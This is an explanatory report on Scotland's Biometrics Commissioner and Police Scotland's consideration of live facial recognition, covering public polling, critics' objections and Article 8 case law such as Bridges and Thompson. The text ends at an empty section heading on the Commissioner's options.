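# The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner on Live Facial Recognition and AI Biometric Tools

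## The Commissioner's office and Police Scotland's consideration of live facial recognition

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Dr Brian Plastow, oversees how policing bodies in Scotland collect, keep, use and destroy biometric data. This is information about a person's body or behaviour that can identify them, such as fingerprints, DNA and photographs of the face. Plastow has taken a leading part in the Scottish debate over live facial recognition (LFR), software that compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a watchlist of images of people who are wanted, missing or under a restriction such as a court order.

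Police forces in England and Wales already use LFR in public places. Police Scotland, the national force, has never used it on the public but has been considering it since 2024. Plastow supports limited use. Since October 2025 he has also asked for primary legislation (an Act of the Scottish Parliament) to govern it.

### The office and its powers

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 established the Commissioner's office. The Commissioner's role is to support and promote the lawful, effective and ethical handling of biometric data by three bodies: Police Scotland; the Scottish Police Authority (SPA), which holds the force's Chief Constable to account; and the Police Investigations and Review Commissioner, who investigates serious incidents involving the police. The Act's definition of biometric data includes photographs and other recordings of any part of the body, so the Commissioner's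 remit covers facial images.

Other police forces fall outside Plastow's oversight. If the British Transport Police, which covers the railways of England, Wales and Scotland, used LFR in Scotland, he would not oversee that use. *Live facial recognition under ‘active consideration’ for football disorder* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes this gap in connection with the Commissioner's latest annual report.

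The office's main instrument is the Code of Practice, which the Commissioner writes. It took effect on 16 November 2022 with the approval of Scottish ministers and the Parliament. Officers and staff of the three bodies must comply with it. Anyone who believes that one of these bodies has mishandled their biometric data can complain to the Commissioner, who can require the body to supply information. If the Commissioner finds a breach, he must publish a report and lay it before the Parliament, unless he thinks the breach is too minor. He may also issue a compliance notice identifying the provision at issue and stating what the body must do and by when. If the body fails to comply without a reasonable excuse, the Commissioner may refer it to the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court. The court can make an enforcement order or treat the failure as if it were contempt of court.

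The Act gives the Commissioner no power to fine. A member of the public cannot sue merely because an officer broke the Code, although courts must take the Code into account where it is relevant. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Statutory Review of Code of Practice* (2025) reported no breaches in almost three years, so there had been little need for enforcement by the autumn of 2025.

Plastow told the Scottish Parliament's Criminal Justice Committee in a letter of 16 March that his office has three members of staff (Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, 2026). He warned that if Police Scotland adopted LFR without primary legislation, complaints could rise beyond what the office could handle.

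### How live and retrospective systems work

Before an LFR deployment, officers choose the images for the watchlist, and the software converts each one into a face template, a code that represents the measurements of a face. Forces in England and Wales typically then park a van with cameras at the site and put up signs. As people walk past, the software finds each face in the video, converts it into a template and compares that template with those on the watchlist. If two templates are similar enough to pass a threshold the police have set, the system alerts an officer. The officer considers necessity and proportionality when deciding whether to act, and is accountable for the decision, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *Discussion Paper on the Potential Adoption of Live Facial Recognition*. If there is no match, the software pixelates the face on the operator's screen and deletes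 the image in a fraction of a second, according to Police Scotland's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025).

Quick deletion limits what the police keep about passers-by, but the system still has to process everyone's face to rule most people out. It can also produce a false positive, a suggested match between images of two different people. An officer who trusts such an alert may stop someone the police were not looking for.

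In retrospective facial search, an investigator submits an existing image of an unidentified person, such as a CCTV still, after the event. The software compares this probe image with a gallery of stored police images and returns possible matches for the investigator to check. Police Scotland has run these searches through the Police National Database (PND), the UK-wide police intelligence database, whose gallery consists of custody photographs. The force suspended them in December 2025, after the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK measurement institute, found demographic bias in the software.

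The force is also seeking to pilot BriefCam, an AI tool that speeds up searches of recorded CCTV footage, on cameras covering Marischal College in Aberdeen. BriefCam can recognise faces, but the proposal excludes that function and relies on matching objects, as O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*.

### Police Scotland's decisions, 2024 to 2026

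In February 2020, after a months-long inquiry, the Scottish Parliament's Justice Sub-Committee on Policing concluded that the live facial recognition technology then available was not fit for Police Scotland to use, according to Modern Scot's *Police Scotland Reconsiders Facial Recognition Six Years…* (2026).

In June 2024, at the first Scottish Biometrics Conference, Martyn Evans, then chair of the SPA, launched what became the National Conversation, a public engagement exercise on LFR that Police Scotland, the SPA and the Commissioner ran together. Police Scotland was to listen and decide on any future use, the SPA was to support and challenge the force, and the Commissioner was to advise on compliance with the Code of Practice and the law. On 10 December 2024 the SPA's Policing Performance Committee received a paper on the early work of the three bodies' joint working group. Police Scotland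 appointed a new lead for LFR that month and revised the plan.

In January and February 2025 the partners developed three use cases, deliberately general, to give the public something concrete to discuss:

- **City and town centre nightlife.** Police would deploy LFR at set times in busy areas where analysis showed a heightened threat, particularly from men who target women and where there was a risk of sexual or other violence.
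- **High-risk missing people.** Cameras at transport hubs, or wherever intelligence pointed, would look for young children, people with dementia and other vulnerable people.
- **Large indoor events.** The watchlist would hold known individuals who posed a risk to the public, such as terrorism suspects, and people whose bail conditions or other restrictions barred them from attending.

Police Scotland reported the results to the committee on 10 June 2025 and said that it wanted further internal discussion before deciding. On 21 August Deputy Chief Constable Jane Connors announced a decision, telling the SPA board that the force had "taken a big step forward". Holyrood's *Police Scotland planning to introduce live facial recognition amid human rights row* presents her words as a plan to introduce the technology. Police Scotland's *Live Facial Recognition* (2025), a paper for the committee dated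 16 September, is worded more carefully. It states that the force would work on the business case, the rules for officers and the costs, and would keep consulting the public, "as we move ahead with Live Facial Recognition".

On 9 February 2026, the chair of the Policing Performance Committee wrote in *Live Facial Recognition* that no decision had been made on implementing LFR "or otherwise" (Hay, 2026). Police Scotland had decided only to continue exploring it. Before any final decision, the SPA would require a code of practice specific to LFR, covering use cases, how officers compile the watchlist and remove entries from it, how the public will know about a deployment, and who may authorise one. It also expected a full set of impact assessments and a business case bringing all of this together. Hay's best estimate was that a decision would take 18 to 24 months, which would put it between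 August 2027 and February 2028.

The August and February statements are compatible if they concern different decisions. The SPA's discussion paper had described the National Conversation as a step to take before Police Scotland chose whether to spend resources on exploring LFR in detail, and the force made that choice in August 2025. Hay was writing about whether officers would ever use LFR on the public, which nobody had yet approved. According to the SPA's *FOI 2025-26-119* (2026), a freedom of information response of 10 March, nobody had trialled, tested, bought or deployed LFR for Police Scotland, and the SPA held no business case for it.

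Official documents also contributed to the confusion, and their tone did differ from that of Hay's article. Police Scotland's September paper invited members to discuss the Chief Constable's decision to progress with LFR "as an additional tool". The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Police Scotland confirms intentions on future use of Live Facial Recognition* (2025) likewise refers to a decision to move ahead with its "future use", which Plastow welcomed. The Scottish Government's published minutes of a September 2025 meeting record the then Justice Secretary asking for extensive consultation and a "careful, phased approach to its introduction". All three treated eventual use as likely, whereas Hay's article returned the emphasis to the approvals still needed.

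It is less clear who would make the final decision. Hay described a business case going to the SPA for a decision. Scottish ministers call deployment an operational matter for the Chief Constable, subject to the SPA's scrutiny. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, told O'Sullivan in the autumn of 2026 that there was "nothing to stop Police Scotland procuring the equipment and using it", though he presumed the force would have to go through the SPA's process first.

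### Football and the November demonstration

Disorder at a football match led to a new argument for LFR in 2026. On 8 March, pitch incursions, assaults and pyrotechnics marred the Scottish Cup quarter-final between Rangers and Celtic at Ibrox, although more than 550 police officers were present. An independent review for the Scottish Football Association called it a "near miss" and blamed failures in planning, communication and matchday safety.

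The proposal to use facial recognition against football disorder came from Craig Naylor, HM Chief Inspector of Constabulary in Scotland, who published his annual report on 20 August. As Paterson (2026) reported in *Use facial recognition tech to stop football fan disorder*, Naylor wanted the authorities to explore and enact measures including restrictions on fan numbers, more rigorous banning orders and requirements to use facial recognition to keep banned people out. He called on government to impose these measures if football's own bodies did not. He thought the remaining question about technology in general was how quickly the police could adopt it safely, ethically and effectively.

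The proposal goes beyond what was put to the public in the National Conversation, where the third use case included people under orders not to attend an event, but only at indoor venues, which excludes football grounds. Supporters objected at once. In its *SFSA Statement of Facial Recognition and Mass Surveillance* (2026), the Scottish Football Supporters Association opposed surveillance that treats innocent supporters like suspects, and recalled that ten years earlier the Scottish Government had rejected a £4 million request from the Scottish Professional Football League for facial recognition. The Scottish Police Federation, which represents officers, saw "little point" in spending millions of pounds on LFR unless officers gained new powers to remove face coverings, according to Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings*.

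On the day Naylor's report came out, Chief Constable Jo Farrell met Neil Gray, the Justice Secretary, who asked for views on the inspectorate's comments. Farrell said the force was giving LFR "active consideration", pointed to its use elsewhere in the UK and acknowledged the ethical issues. Any proposal would need a clear business case and go through the SPA. Modern Scot notes that the minutes, which the government published on 12 October, do not record any approval of a deployment or any proposed locations.

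Police Scotland then planned to see the technology in practice for the first time. Assistant Chief Constable David Ferry told O'Sullivan in October that a demonstration of current LFR would take place in November 2026 and would inform any submissions to the SPA. Force insiders described it as an "internal demo" with no impact on the public. No public account of the demonstration had appeared by early December, so it is unconfirmed whether it went ahead. Even if it did, Hay's list of requirements would still apply.

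### What the Scottish public thinks

Police Scotland said it reached its August 2025 decision after considering the outcomes of the National Conversation. The survey was open to anyone and ran on the Police Scotland and SPA websites from 10 April to 4 May 2025. The partners publicised it on social media, and special interest groups shared it with their networks. Of the 2,694 respondents, 49% were very or somewhat comfortable with Police Scotland using LFR, and 48% were very or somewhat uncomfortable.

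Comfort rose to about 60% for the use cases. A general promise to use LFR only in specific circumstances had less effect, with 30% saying it would make them more comfortable and 48% reporting no change. Some 64% agreed that Police Scotland should carry out further public engagement. Police Scotland warned that the sample did not represent the Scottish population. The force also received too few responses from some groups to break down the results by ethnicity or disability. This omission is important because people suspect the technology of racial bias.

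The partners also held five focus groups in April with representatives of 26 organisations from criminal justice, equalities, victim support, academia and government. None of the participants supported LFR without qualification. They asked about bias, oversight, the authorisation of deployments and the purpose of using LFR at all, and several wanted primary legislation. Most of the organisations that sent separate written submissions opposed introducing LFR. About 70 delegates discussed the findings at a conference on 16 May, where they disagreed about whether the conversation should continue. The focus groups and the conference are good evidence of the objections a proposal would have to meet, but not of how many people share them.

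Opinion polls are more favourable. In his March 2026 letter, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner cited three polls on whether people agreed with the police using face-identifying technology in public places to find those who may be wanted.

| Exercise | How people came to take part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 poll by ScotCen | Survey on police use of biometric data | 66% agreed |
| 2025 poll by the Diffley Partnership | Annual survey on confidence in policing | 72% agreed |
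| National Conversation survey, 2025 | Open online survey about LFR | 49% comfortable, 48% uncomfortable |
| 2026 poll by the Diffley Partnership | Annual survey on confidence in policing | 65% agreed, 22% disagreed, 11% neither, 2% did not know |

Self-selection probably explains much of the gap. People with strong views on LFR had a reason to seek out the survey, and campaigning groups had a reason to circulate it. Consistent with this, only about 3% of survey respondents did not take a side, compared with 13% in the 2026 poll who took neither side or did not know.

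The questions also differ. The polls mention finding people wanted by the police, a purpose few people would dispute, but leave out the scanning of everybody else. The open survey measured comfort with LFR in policing generally, and a person can agree that the police should use a tool and still feel uneasy about it. The Scottish Police Authority described the 66% result as "not specifically relating to LFR", and the question's wording could equally cover a later search of CCTV images. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The same discussion paper mentions another poll in which 75% favoured police adoption of LFR, although it does not give the question.

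Plastow concluded from the polls that three times as many citizens support such technologies as oppose them. That is about right for 2026, when 65% were in support and 22% were opposed, but he gave no figures for opposition in 2021 or 2025. Support in 2026 was also the lowest of the three years, seven points below 2025. More importantly, the ratio is for facial identification of wanted people, so it is reasonable evidence that most Scots accept that aim but weaker evidence that they accept LFR as the means. Even for the use cases in the open survey, with which about 60% of respondents were comfortable, the ratio would be closer to three to two if most of the rest were uncomfortable.

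Opponents have overstated the figures in the other direction. In Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners slam Scottish police watchdog’s demands for more facial recognition* (2026), Jack Coulson said "almost half of Scots" were uncomfortable with LFR. Judging by the number, this appears to come from the open survey. If so, it describes almost half of the people who chose to respond.

In a later consultation, held between 8 January and 4 March 2026, Police Scotland and the SPA's forensic services sought views on a draft strategy for all biometrics. They received 1,040 online responses and held sessions with 45 young people. Police Scotland's *Joint Biometrics Strategy 2025-30 Consultation* (2026) reports that most respondents supported police use of biometrics, provided that it was fair, proportionate and accountable, but that LFR attracted "considerably higher levels of public concern" than other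 biometric technologies. The force added an explanation of the different kinds of facial recognition and their current status. It also renamed an outcome that respondents had disliked, changing "Maximising Technology" to "Safer Communities through Ethical use of Technologies".

Ferry later cited this consultation as showing public support for new technologies as well as a need for scrutiny. It does not show support for LFR, because Police Scotland stated on the consultation page that it was not seeking views on emerging facial matching technologies at that stage. Police Scotland had said in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*, that a formal public consultation using recognised polling methods would have to come before any decision on LFR, and the strategy consultation did not meet that requirement.

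## What the Commissioner supports, and who disagrees

Plastow made his fullest case for LFR in a blog post on the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's website on 9 June 2025, the day before Police Scotland reported the results of the National Conversation. He supported the force's future use of LFR, mainly to protect women, girls and children from male violence but also for other proportionate law enforcement purposes. He has kept to that position, but he has changed his view of what law is needed, and on that point he is now closer to some of his critics than to Scottish ministers.

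### The case for live facial recognition

Plastow began with section 20 of the Police and Fire Reform (Scotland) Act, which requires constables to prevent and detect crime, maintain order, and protect life and property. He argued that the duty to protect life gives policing a broader role in Scotland than in England and Wales, and that the duty extends to potential victims as well as people already harmed.

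His main example was registered sex offenders. Scotland has more than 7,000, and the authorities manage about 68% of them in the community through measures such as Sexual Harm Prevention Orders, which can ban an offender from unsupervised contact with children. No officer could know all these people by sight. LFR could pick one out of a crowd, and officers could then check whether that person was obeying their order.

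The blog describes a case that the Metropolitan Police published in May 2025. LFR cameras alerted officers to a registered sex offender, whom they found with a six-year-old girl. Her mother did not know about his record. The man was breaching an order not to be alone with a child under 14, and had a lock knife hidden in his belt buckle. He went to prison for two years. Plastow wrote that the technology can prompt officers to intervene when they otherwise might not.

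The case shows how LFR can protect a child, though not how often it does. Plastow's figures on domestic abuse support his argument less directly. In 81% of incidents the victim is female and the offender male, but victims generally know who their abuser is, so LFR would help mainly where the police were already looking for a suspect and could not find him.

Plastow also argued that the police do not have to choose between privacy and public protection. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a public authority to interfere with privacy if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary, for example to protect the rights of others. It could therefore permit LFR in principle. Most of his critics dispute that existing law is specific enough and that LFR is necessary, and Article 8 does not settle either point in his favour.

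His other examples were a terrorist attack like the Manchester Arena bombing and the abduction of a child, where the police might have good intelligence about known individuals but no LFR to look for them. In his letter of March 2026, the Commissioner added serious organised crime, including county lines drug dealing, in which city gangs supply drugs to smaller towns. The Home Office is paying for 50 vans so that every force in England and Wales can use LFR, and he warned that denying it to Police Scotland could lead organised crime groups to move activity to Scotland and could undermine UK-wide work against trafficking and terrorism.

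Plastow offered no evidence that crime would move to areas without LFR. Researchers could look for such displacement, because 13 forces in England and Wales were using LFR by May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Will Scotland be the first nation to pass primary legislation* (2026). The point about coordination is easier to accept, because people wanted in England do travel to Scotland.

Craig Naylor, the chief inspector of constabulary, has made a similar case. As well as his proposal for football, he argued that responsible use of drones and facial recognition could reduce the threat from high-risk sex offenders, organised crime groups and violent offenders, as STV News reported in *Police urged to consider facial recognition to tackle crime and football violence*.

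### His conditions

Plastow's support depends on how the police would use the technology. In statements between June 2025 and March 2026 he asked for:

- lawful use, which includes compliance with UK data protection law and the Code of Practice
- use that is limited, proportionate and strictly necessary
- custody photographs of good enough quality
- software with transparent algorithms that addresses accuracy and bias
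- policies, procedures and governance arrangements
- unambiguous evidence of need and of public support.

The condition about photographs comes from a review of retrospective facial search by Plastow and the inspectorate of constabulary, which found that Police Scotland's custody images were too poor to upload to the PND. The force has since invested in high-resolution cameras for its custody facilities.

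His wording on necessity has become stricter. In June 2025 he asked for proportionate use. By October he wanted use to be "proportionate and necessary", as quoted in Police Professional's *Police Scotland praised over ‘significant reduction’ in children’s biometric data*. By March 2026 he wanted it to be "strictly necessary", a phrase he also quoted from the EU's AI Act. He did not say what error rate or level of public support would satisfy him, so it would be hard to show that Police Scotland had met all his conditions.

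Plastow strongly prefers primary legislation, which he has called "by far the best and safest route", but he does not treat it as a condition. He has explained how a revised Code could govern LFR without it.

### How his view changed

Plastow was open to LFR well before the National Conversation. Police Oracle's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner open to use of live facial recognition* reported that in October 2022 he suggested it could "enhance public safety" in certain circumstances. Biometric Update's *Broadside from Scotland* reported that in January 2024 he repeated his qualified support in a 12-page paper. In the same paper, which predates his call for an Act, he also warned of "democratic backsliding" and inappropriate biometric surveillance.

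In the June 2025 blog, he wrote that any decision to adopt LFR would "rightly be one for the Chief Constable". He ended by saying that if Scotland had no LFR available in an emergency, that should only be because the Chief Constable had decided against it, and not because of anyone who lacked operational responsibility and democratic accountability for policing.

Plastow backed primary legislation in October 2025, just after the Scottish National Party (SNP), which governs Scotland, passed a conference resolution that the police should not introduce LFR without an Act. He said he agreed that legislation would allow a proper debate in Parliament, and that without it the police must rely on "a patchwork of other laws", according to Biometric Update's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner backs regulating LFR with primary legislation*. He thought an Act would also help set clear boundaries on necessity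 and proportionality.

His language then became stronger. In March 2026 he warned that LFR without such a law could change the relationship between citizen and state by treating ordinary people as "digital suspects". In September he called it "highly intrusive" and said it "constitutes mass public surveillance", as O'Sullivan reported in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation* (2026). In June 2025 he had criticised people "preoccupied with notions of the 'surveillance state'", giving a Big Brother Watch campaign as an example. His September description of LFR was close to theirs, but he was still advising Parliament that Police Scotland should have access to it.

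These statements are mostly consistent. Parliament can set the limits and leave the Chief Constable to decide whether to use LFR within them, and in March 2026 Plastow still wrote of the Chief Constable judging what was operationally necessary. However, the blog's closing argument conflicts with what he said later. Members of the Scottish Parliament have no operational responsibility for policing, yet an Act could forbid a use that the Chief Constable wanted. Plastow has changed his mind about who may set the limits but has not acknowledged it, and in his March letter he refers to the blog as if his advice had stayed the same.

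### The remark about effectiveness

Two of Plastow's reported remarks seem to count against his support for LFR. He said that facial recognition is "nowhere near as effective as the police claim it is" and that forces in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework". Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* attributes both remarks to a May 2026 Guardian report.

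The first comment, as quoted, does not distinguish between live and retrospective use of facial recognition by police. The context suggests Plastow had LFR at least partly in mind. In the same report, William Webster, his counterpart for England and Wales, discussed the growth in deployments. For a talk on 21 May, Plastow planned to use LFR in England and Wales to explain the difference between effective algorithms and effective policing systems, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner at Scottish Public Sector AI Conference* (2026). He had been more specific about retrospective search two months earlier, when he told the committee that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches in 2024/25 had produced no potential match.

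Plastow can consistently believe that LFR is useful and that the police exaggerate its usefulness. His remark is harder to reconcile with *From ambivalence to assurance*, an article he wrote for 1919 Magazine a few months later. It supports investment in LFR by citing "successful evaluations", including one by the Metropolitan Police. If forces mark their own homework, that evaluation needs independent confirmation before Scotland relies on it.

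### Police Scotland and ministers

Police Scotland makes a similar case to Plastow's. Chief Constable Jo Farrell told ministers in August 2026 that LFR helps to identify high-risk individuals and supports public safety, and Assistant Chief Constable David Ferry spoke of "a duty to use new technologies" to safeguard communities, as O'Sullivan reported. The force has not ruled out legislation. Biometric Update's *Scottish police confirm live facial recognition plans* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Deputy Chief Constable Bex Smith listed the role of primary legislation, bias and independent oversight among the matters the force was examining.

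Ministers regard deployment as an operational matter for the Chief Constable. The best argument for this is that if ministers could approve or forbid particular tactics, they could steer the police for political ends. Ministers also deny that there is a legal vacuum. Holyrood's *Biometrics commissioner urges primary legislation on facial recognition in policing* reports that the response to Plastow's call for an Act was that data protection law, the European Convention on Human Rights and his own Code would apply.

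Plastow accepts the Chief Constable's operational independence but considers the Code second best. He wrote to the Justice Secretary, Neil Gray, on 25 May 2026, after the King's Speech confirmed that the UK Government would legislate for LFR in England and Wales. Gray (2026) replied on 11 June that public trust would require assurances, and welcomed Police Scotland and the SPA's commitment to better inform any decision. The Scottish Government intends to ensure that police use is lawful before deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

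Operational independence is a good reason for ministers not to choose where the cameras go, but a weaker reason for Parliament not to legislate, since Parliament can set general rules without directing any operation. Webster agrees that ministers describe the current law accurately, but he told O'Sullivan that without an Act, Police Scotland would be left to decide what is necessary and proportionate.

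Plastow has been harsher about the SNP. In the 1919 article he asked why the party trusts supermarkets to catch shoplifters with LFR more than it trusts the Chief Constable to catch murderers and terrorists. The comparison is partly fair, because Scottish shops already use LFR with private watchlists. But he overstated it by claiming, without giving evidence, that anyone who has used a supermarket self-checkout in Scotland has experienced LFR. Police use also has more serious consequences, because officers can arrest people. Above all, the SNP resolution called for an Act before any use, an idea Plastow had endorsed in October 2025.

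### Groups that want the plans abandoned

On 26 August 2025, 14 organisations, including Liberty, Privacy International and Sikhs in Scotland, called on Police Scotland to "immediately abandon any plans" for LFR. Their joint statement appears in Big Brother Watch's *Rights and equalities groups condemn Police Scotland’s decision* (2025). The signatories acknowledged that their views differed. Some considered LFR incompatible with human rights. Others were concerned about discrimination, weak safeguards, the lack of evidence that it was necessary, or the lack of a legal basis and a democratic mandate.

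Liz Thomson of Amnesty International made the broadest argument. In Amnesty International UK's *Rights and equalities groups condemn Police Scotland’s decision*, she called LFR "a tool of mass surveillance" and said that governments around the world use facial recognition to stifle protest and harass minorities. Her objection would apply even to a more accurate system, because people may stay away from a demonstration if they know the police can identify them in the crowd. Jatin Haria of the Coalition for Racial Equality and Rights argued that biased technology would damage relations between communities and the police and undermine policing by consent, the principle that police authority depends on public support.

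Plastow answered such arguments most directly in the blog, which came before this statement. There he said that the debate rightly covers civil liberties but neglects victims and the duty of the police to keep people safe. He has also cited NPL tests that found no significant bias in the Metropolitan Police's software at suitable settings. He largely agrees with the groups about the lack of a democratic mandate, which is why he wants Parliament to debate a bill.

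An Act would therefore satisfy only some of the signatories' concerns. Plastow now accepts that LFR is mass surveillance, but believes safeguards can make it legitimate. Anyone who thinks scanning a whole crowd is wrong in itself will still object, even under a better law.

### The equality, human rights and children's bodies

Three public bodies were more cautious. Two days before the blog post, Scotland's children's commissioner, the Scottish Human Rights Commission and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which regulates equality law across Britain, wrote jointly to Deputy Chief Constable Smith. In the Scottish Human Rights Commission's *Consideration of the use of live facial recognition technology* (2025), they raised "significant concerns" and asked to help shape any consultation, but did not ask the force to abandon LFR.

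The main objection, from the children's commissioner and the Scottish Human Rights Commission, was that without a specific legal basis LFR might fail the requirement that interference with rights be "in accordance with the law". Police Scotland could then face a legal challenge and damage to its reputation. The Equality and Human Rights Commission warned that forces may lack the data on characteristics such as race and sex needed to check watchlists and deployments for discrimination. All three were concerned that the SPA's paper on LFR had not specifically considered children's rights, even though Scotland incorporated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child into its law in 2024.

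Plastow has not published a point-by-point reply, although the children's commissioner and the Scottish Human Rights Commission both take part in his advisory group. His later support for an Act largely meets their legal objection. His answer on children is less complete, because he treats LFR as a way to protect them from offenders, while the bodies were also concerned about the privacy and freedom of children who walk past the cameras.

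### The 2020 sub-committee

The Scottish Parliament's Justice Sub-Committee on Policing held three evidence sessions during its inquiry, which ran from October 2019 to February 2020. At the time, Police Scotland hoped to introduce facial recognition by 2026 and had predicted that the strategy containing that plan would have a positive effect on equality. The sub-committee heard evidence to the contrary. Its report, *Facial recognition*, concluded that the available live software discriminated against women and people from ethnic minorities, and that there was therefore "no justifiable basis" for investing in it.

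The members limited their conclusion to the software available at the time and did not ask for a permanent ban. They accepted that the police need tools to fight crime. Before any decision to introduce LFR, they wanted a robust and transparent assessment of whether it was necessary and accurate, and an understanding of how it would affect communities. They also expected Police Scotland to show that legislation provided for its use.

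In the 1919 article, Plastow replied that he had disagreed with the sub-committee in 2020 and still did, and that its ambivalence had fed "a moral panic". He gave its scrutiny of cyber kiosks, devices that officers use to search mobile phones, as an earlier example. He thought members had delayed an important tool over doubts about its legal basis, although senior counsel and the Crown Office later confirmed that it was lawful. But the inspectorate of constabulary had found a separate problem in 2019, that Police Scotland and the SPA did not carry out impact assessments before buying the kiosks.

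The article does not address the sub-committee's finding of bias. Newer test results could weaken that finding for the software now in use, but they would not show that members were wrong in 2020. Members also asked for evidence of necessity and accuracy, and for a basis in legislation. Plastow now asks for something close to this, so the disagreement is narrower than his language suggests.

### AI-enabled cameras, inferential biometrics and BriefCam

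Plastow wrote the 1919 article mainly to urge ministers to replace Scotland's national strategy for public space CCTV, which dates from 2011. *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* (Liang, 2026) reported his call on 7 September. Plastow objected that the strategy does not deal with facial recognition. Since 2011, he wrote, councils and the police have greatly expanded their joint camera networks and begun to analyse footage with AI software. Scotland also has no surveillance camera commissioner or code, so external oversight of these networks relies on data protection law.

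He wants ministers to introduce a modern code and consider extending his remit to public space surveillance. He has also argued for oversight of other criminal justice agencies, including prisons, that share biometric data. Webster supports a stronger role for the office but warned that its limited powers, capacity and resources may "restrict effective oversight", according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics watchdog backs expanded oversight role for Scotland*.

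A Scottish camera code would have to be explicit about LFR. Plastow told the committee in March that the code in England and Wales does not cater for police use of LFR, but Webster, who maintains that code, says it covers LFR.

Plastow does not appear to have stated a public position on inferential biometrics, software that infers a person's traits, emotions or behaviour instead of confirming who they are. The closest is a general comment he made in October 2025, reported by FutureScot, that the Code remained fit for purpose but might need updating because of the rise of AI in policing and its use in biometric technologies. Inferential software would be a difficult case for the Code, which covers information that can identify someone. That includes a recording of a face, but it is less clear that it includes a guess about the person's mood.

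Police Scotland said on 29 September 2026 that it had approved a pilot of BriefCam, the video search tool, using around 100 cameras in Aberdeen from 14 September to 14 December. Senior officers and the SPA will then consider a national rollout. Police Scotland (2024) had earlier surveyed the public and its own staff about the software and received 1,369 responses. In that survey, 52% said they would feel safer knowing that the force could use it in their area, and 84% wanted clear guidelines.

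Officers can search for a description such as a red jacket, but they cannot switch on the facial recognition function during the pilot. This partly addresses Jake Hurfurt's warning in Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fears loom over Police Scotland’s new tech* (2024) that such technology could become normalised and creep further into daily life. Some privacy risk remains, because someone in distinctive clothing may be easy to follow from camera to camera even if the software never identifies them.

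In the 1919 article, Plastow named BriefCam as an example of the AI products whose use has grown since 2011. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the Aberdeen pilot.

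## Whether live facial recognition needs its own law

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and police interfere with that right when they scan faces in the street. Police Scotland may need a new Act to justify the interference, depending on how specific its legal authority has to be. Courts in England and Wales have ruled on this question twice. Their decisions do not bind Scottish courts, but Scottish judges apply the same Convention and would give the rulings weight.

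### The Article 8 test

A public authority that interferes with private life has to meet these requirements:

- **A basis in law.** People must be able to find the rules and foresee, in general terms, how officers will apply them. The rules must also guard against arbitrary decisions.
- **A legitimate aim**, such as preventing crime or protecting other people's rights.
- **Necessity and proportionality.** The aim must justify the interference, and the police should not go further than they need to.

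The courts count legislation, common law (which judges develop through their decisions) and published police policies as "law" here. Officers can keep some discretion, provided the rules prevent decisions based on what Lord Bingham, in an earlier case about police searches, called "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

The Scottish Police Authority expects the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and UK data protection law to regulate any use of LFR in Scotland. The Code of Practice and guidance from the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, would support them. None of these sets out who may go on an LFR watchlist or where the police may put the cameras. Those rules would have to come from an Act, a revised Code or Police Scotland's own policy.

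### Bridges: a policy that was too vague

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, with legal support from Liberty. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because the force's policy left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the technology. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to check whether its software was biased by race or sex, though the court did not find that it was.

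Bridges lost his argument that the use of LFR had been disproportionate. The judges thought its effect on him was negligible, and that a slight effect on one person did not carry more weight because the cameras had also scanned many others. This reasoning weakens objections to LFR that rest mainly on the number of faces scanned.

The judgment did not require an Act of Parliament. South Wales Police could correct the faults by writing clearer rules and checking the software, and it later resumed using LFR without new legislation.

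### Thompson and Carlo: a policy that was clear enough

On 23 February 2024, LFR cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer community worker, to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to the High Court over the policy the force adopted in September 2024, after the stop.

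The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) sets out the three purposes for which the policy allows LFR:

- at crime hotspots, and hotspots for missing people
- in protective security operations, including at major events
- where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted or missing person is likely to be.

The policy also sets detailed criteria for watchlists and requires senior-level authorisation. Before every deployment, officers must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest. South Wales Police had lacked constraints of this kind.

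The claimants argued that the policy still allowed LFR across large parts of London, because officers could use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. The judges took this to mean the force's collective experience, applied alongside crime data and intelligence, not an individual officer's hunch. They also noted that, under the policy, the number of people passing a location is not a reason to deploy LFR there.

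Police Scotland has no comparable policy yet. The National Conversation's use cases, such as "populated areas" with a "heightened threat", would probably be too vague to survive the same challenge.

The ruling in the Metropolitan Police's favour was narrow. The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use LFR, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They raised racial discrimination only in support of their main argument, and the evidence before the judges did not persuade them that it made the policy unlawful. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, identified other issues that the court left open. The Metropolitan Police uses watchlists of 10,000 to 17,000 names, and the claimants' lawyers argued that it had used identical lists in different places. The judges agreed that two lists of exactly the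 same size were hard to explain as coincidence. Reusing a list could affect whether the force was following its own policy, but the case concerned what the policy said, not how officers applied it.

No appeal appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. For now, the ruling is good authority that a detailed police policy can meet the first requirement of Article 8, but not that LFR is necessary.

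### The Commissioner's three options

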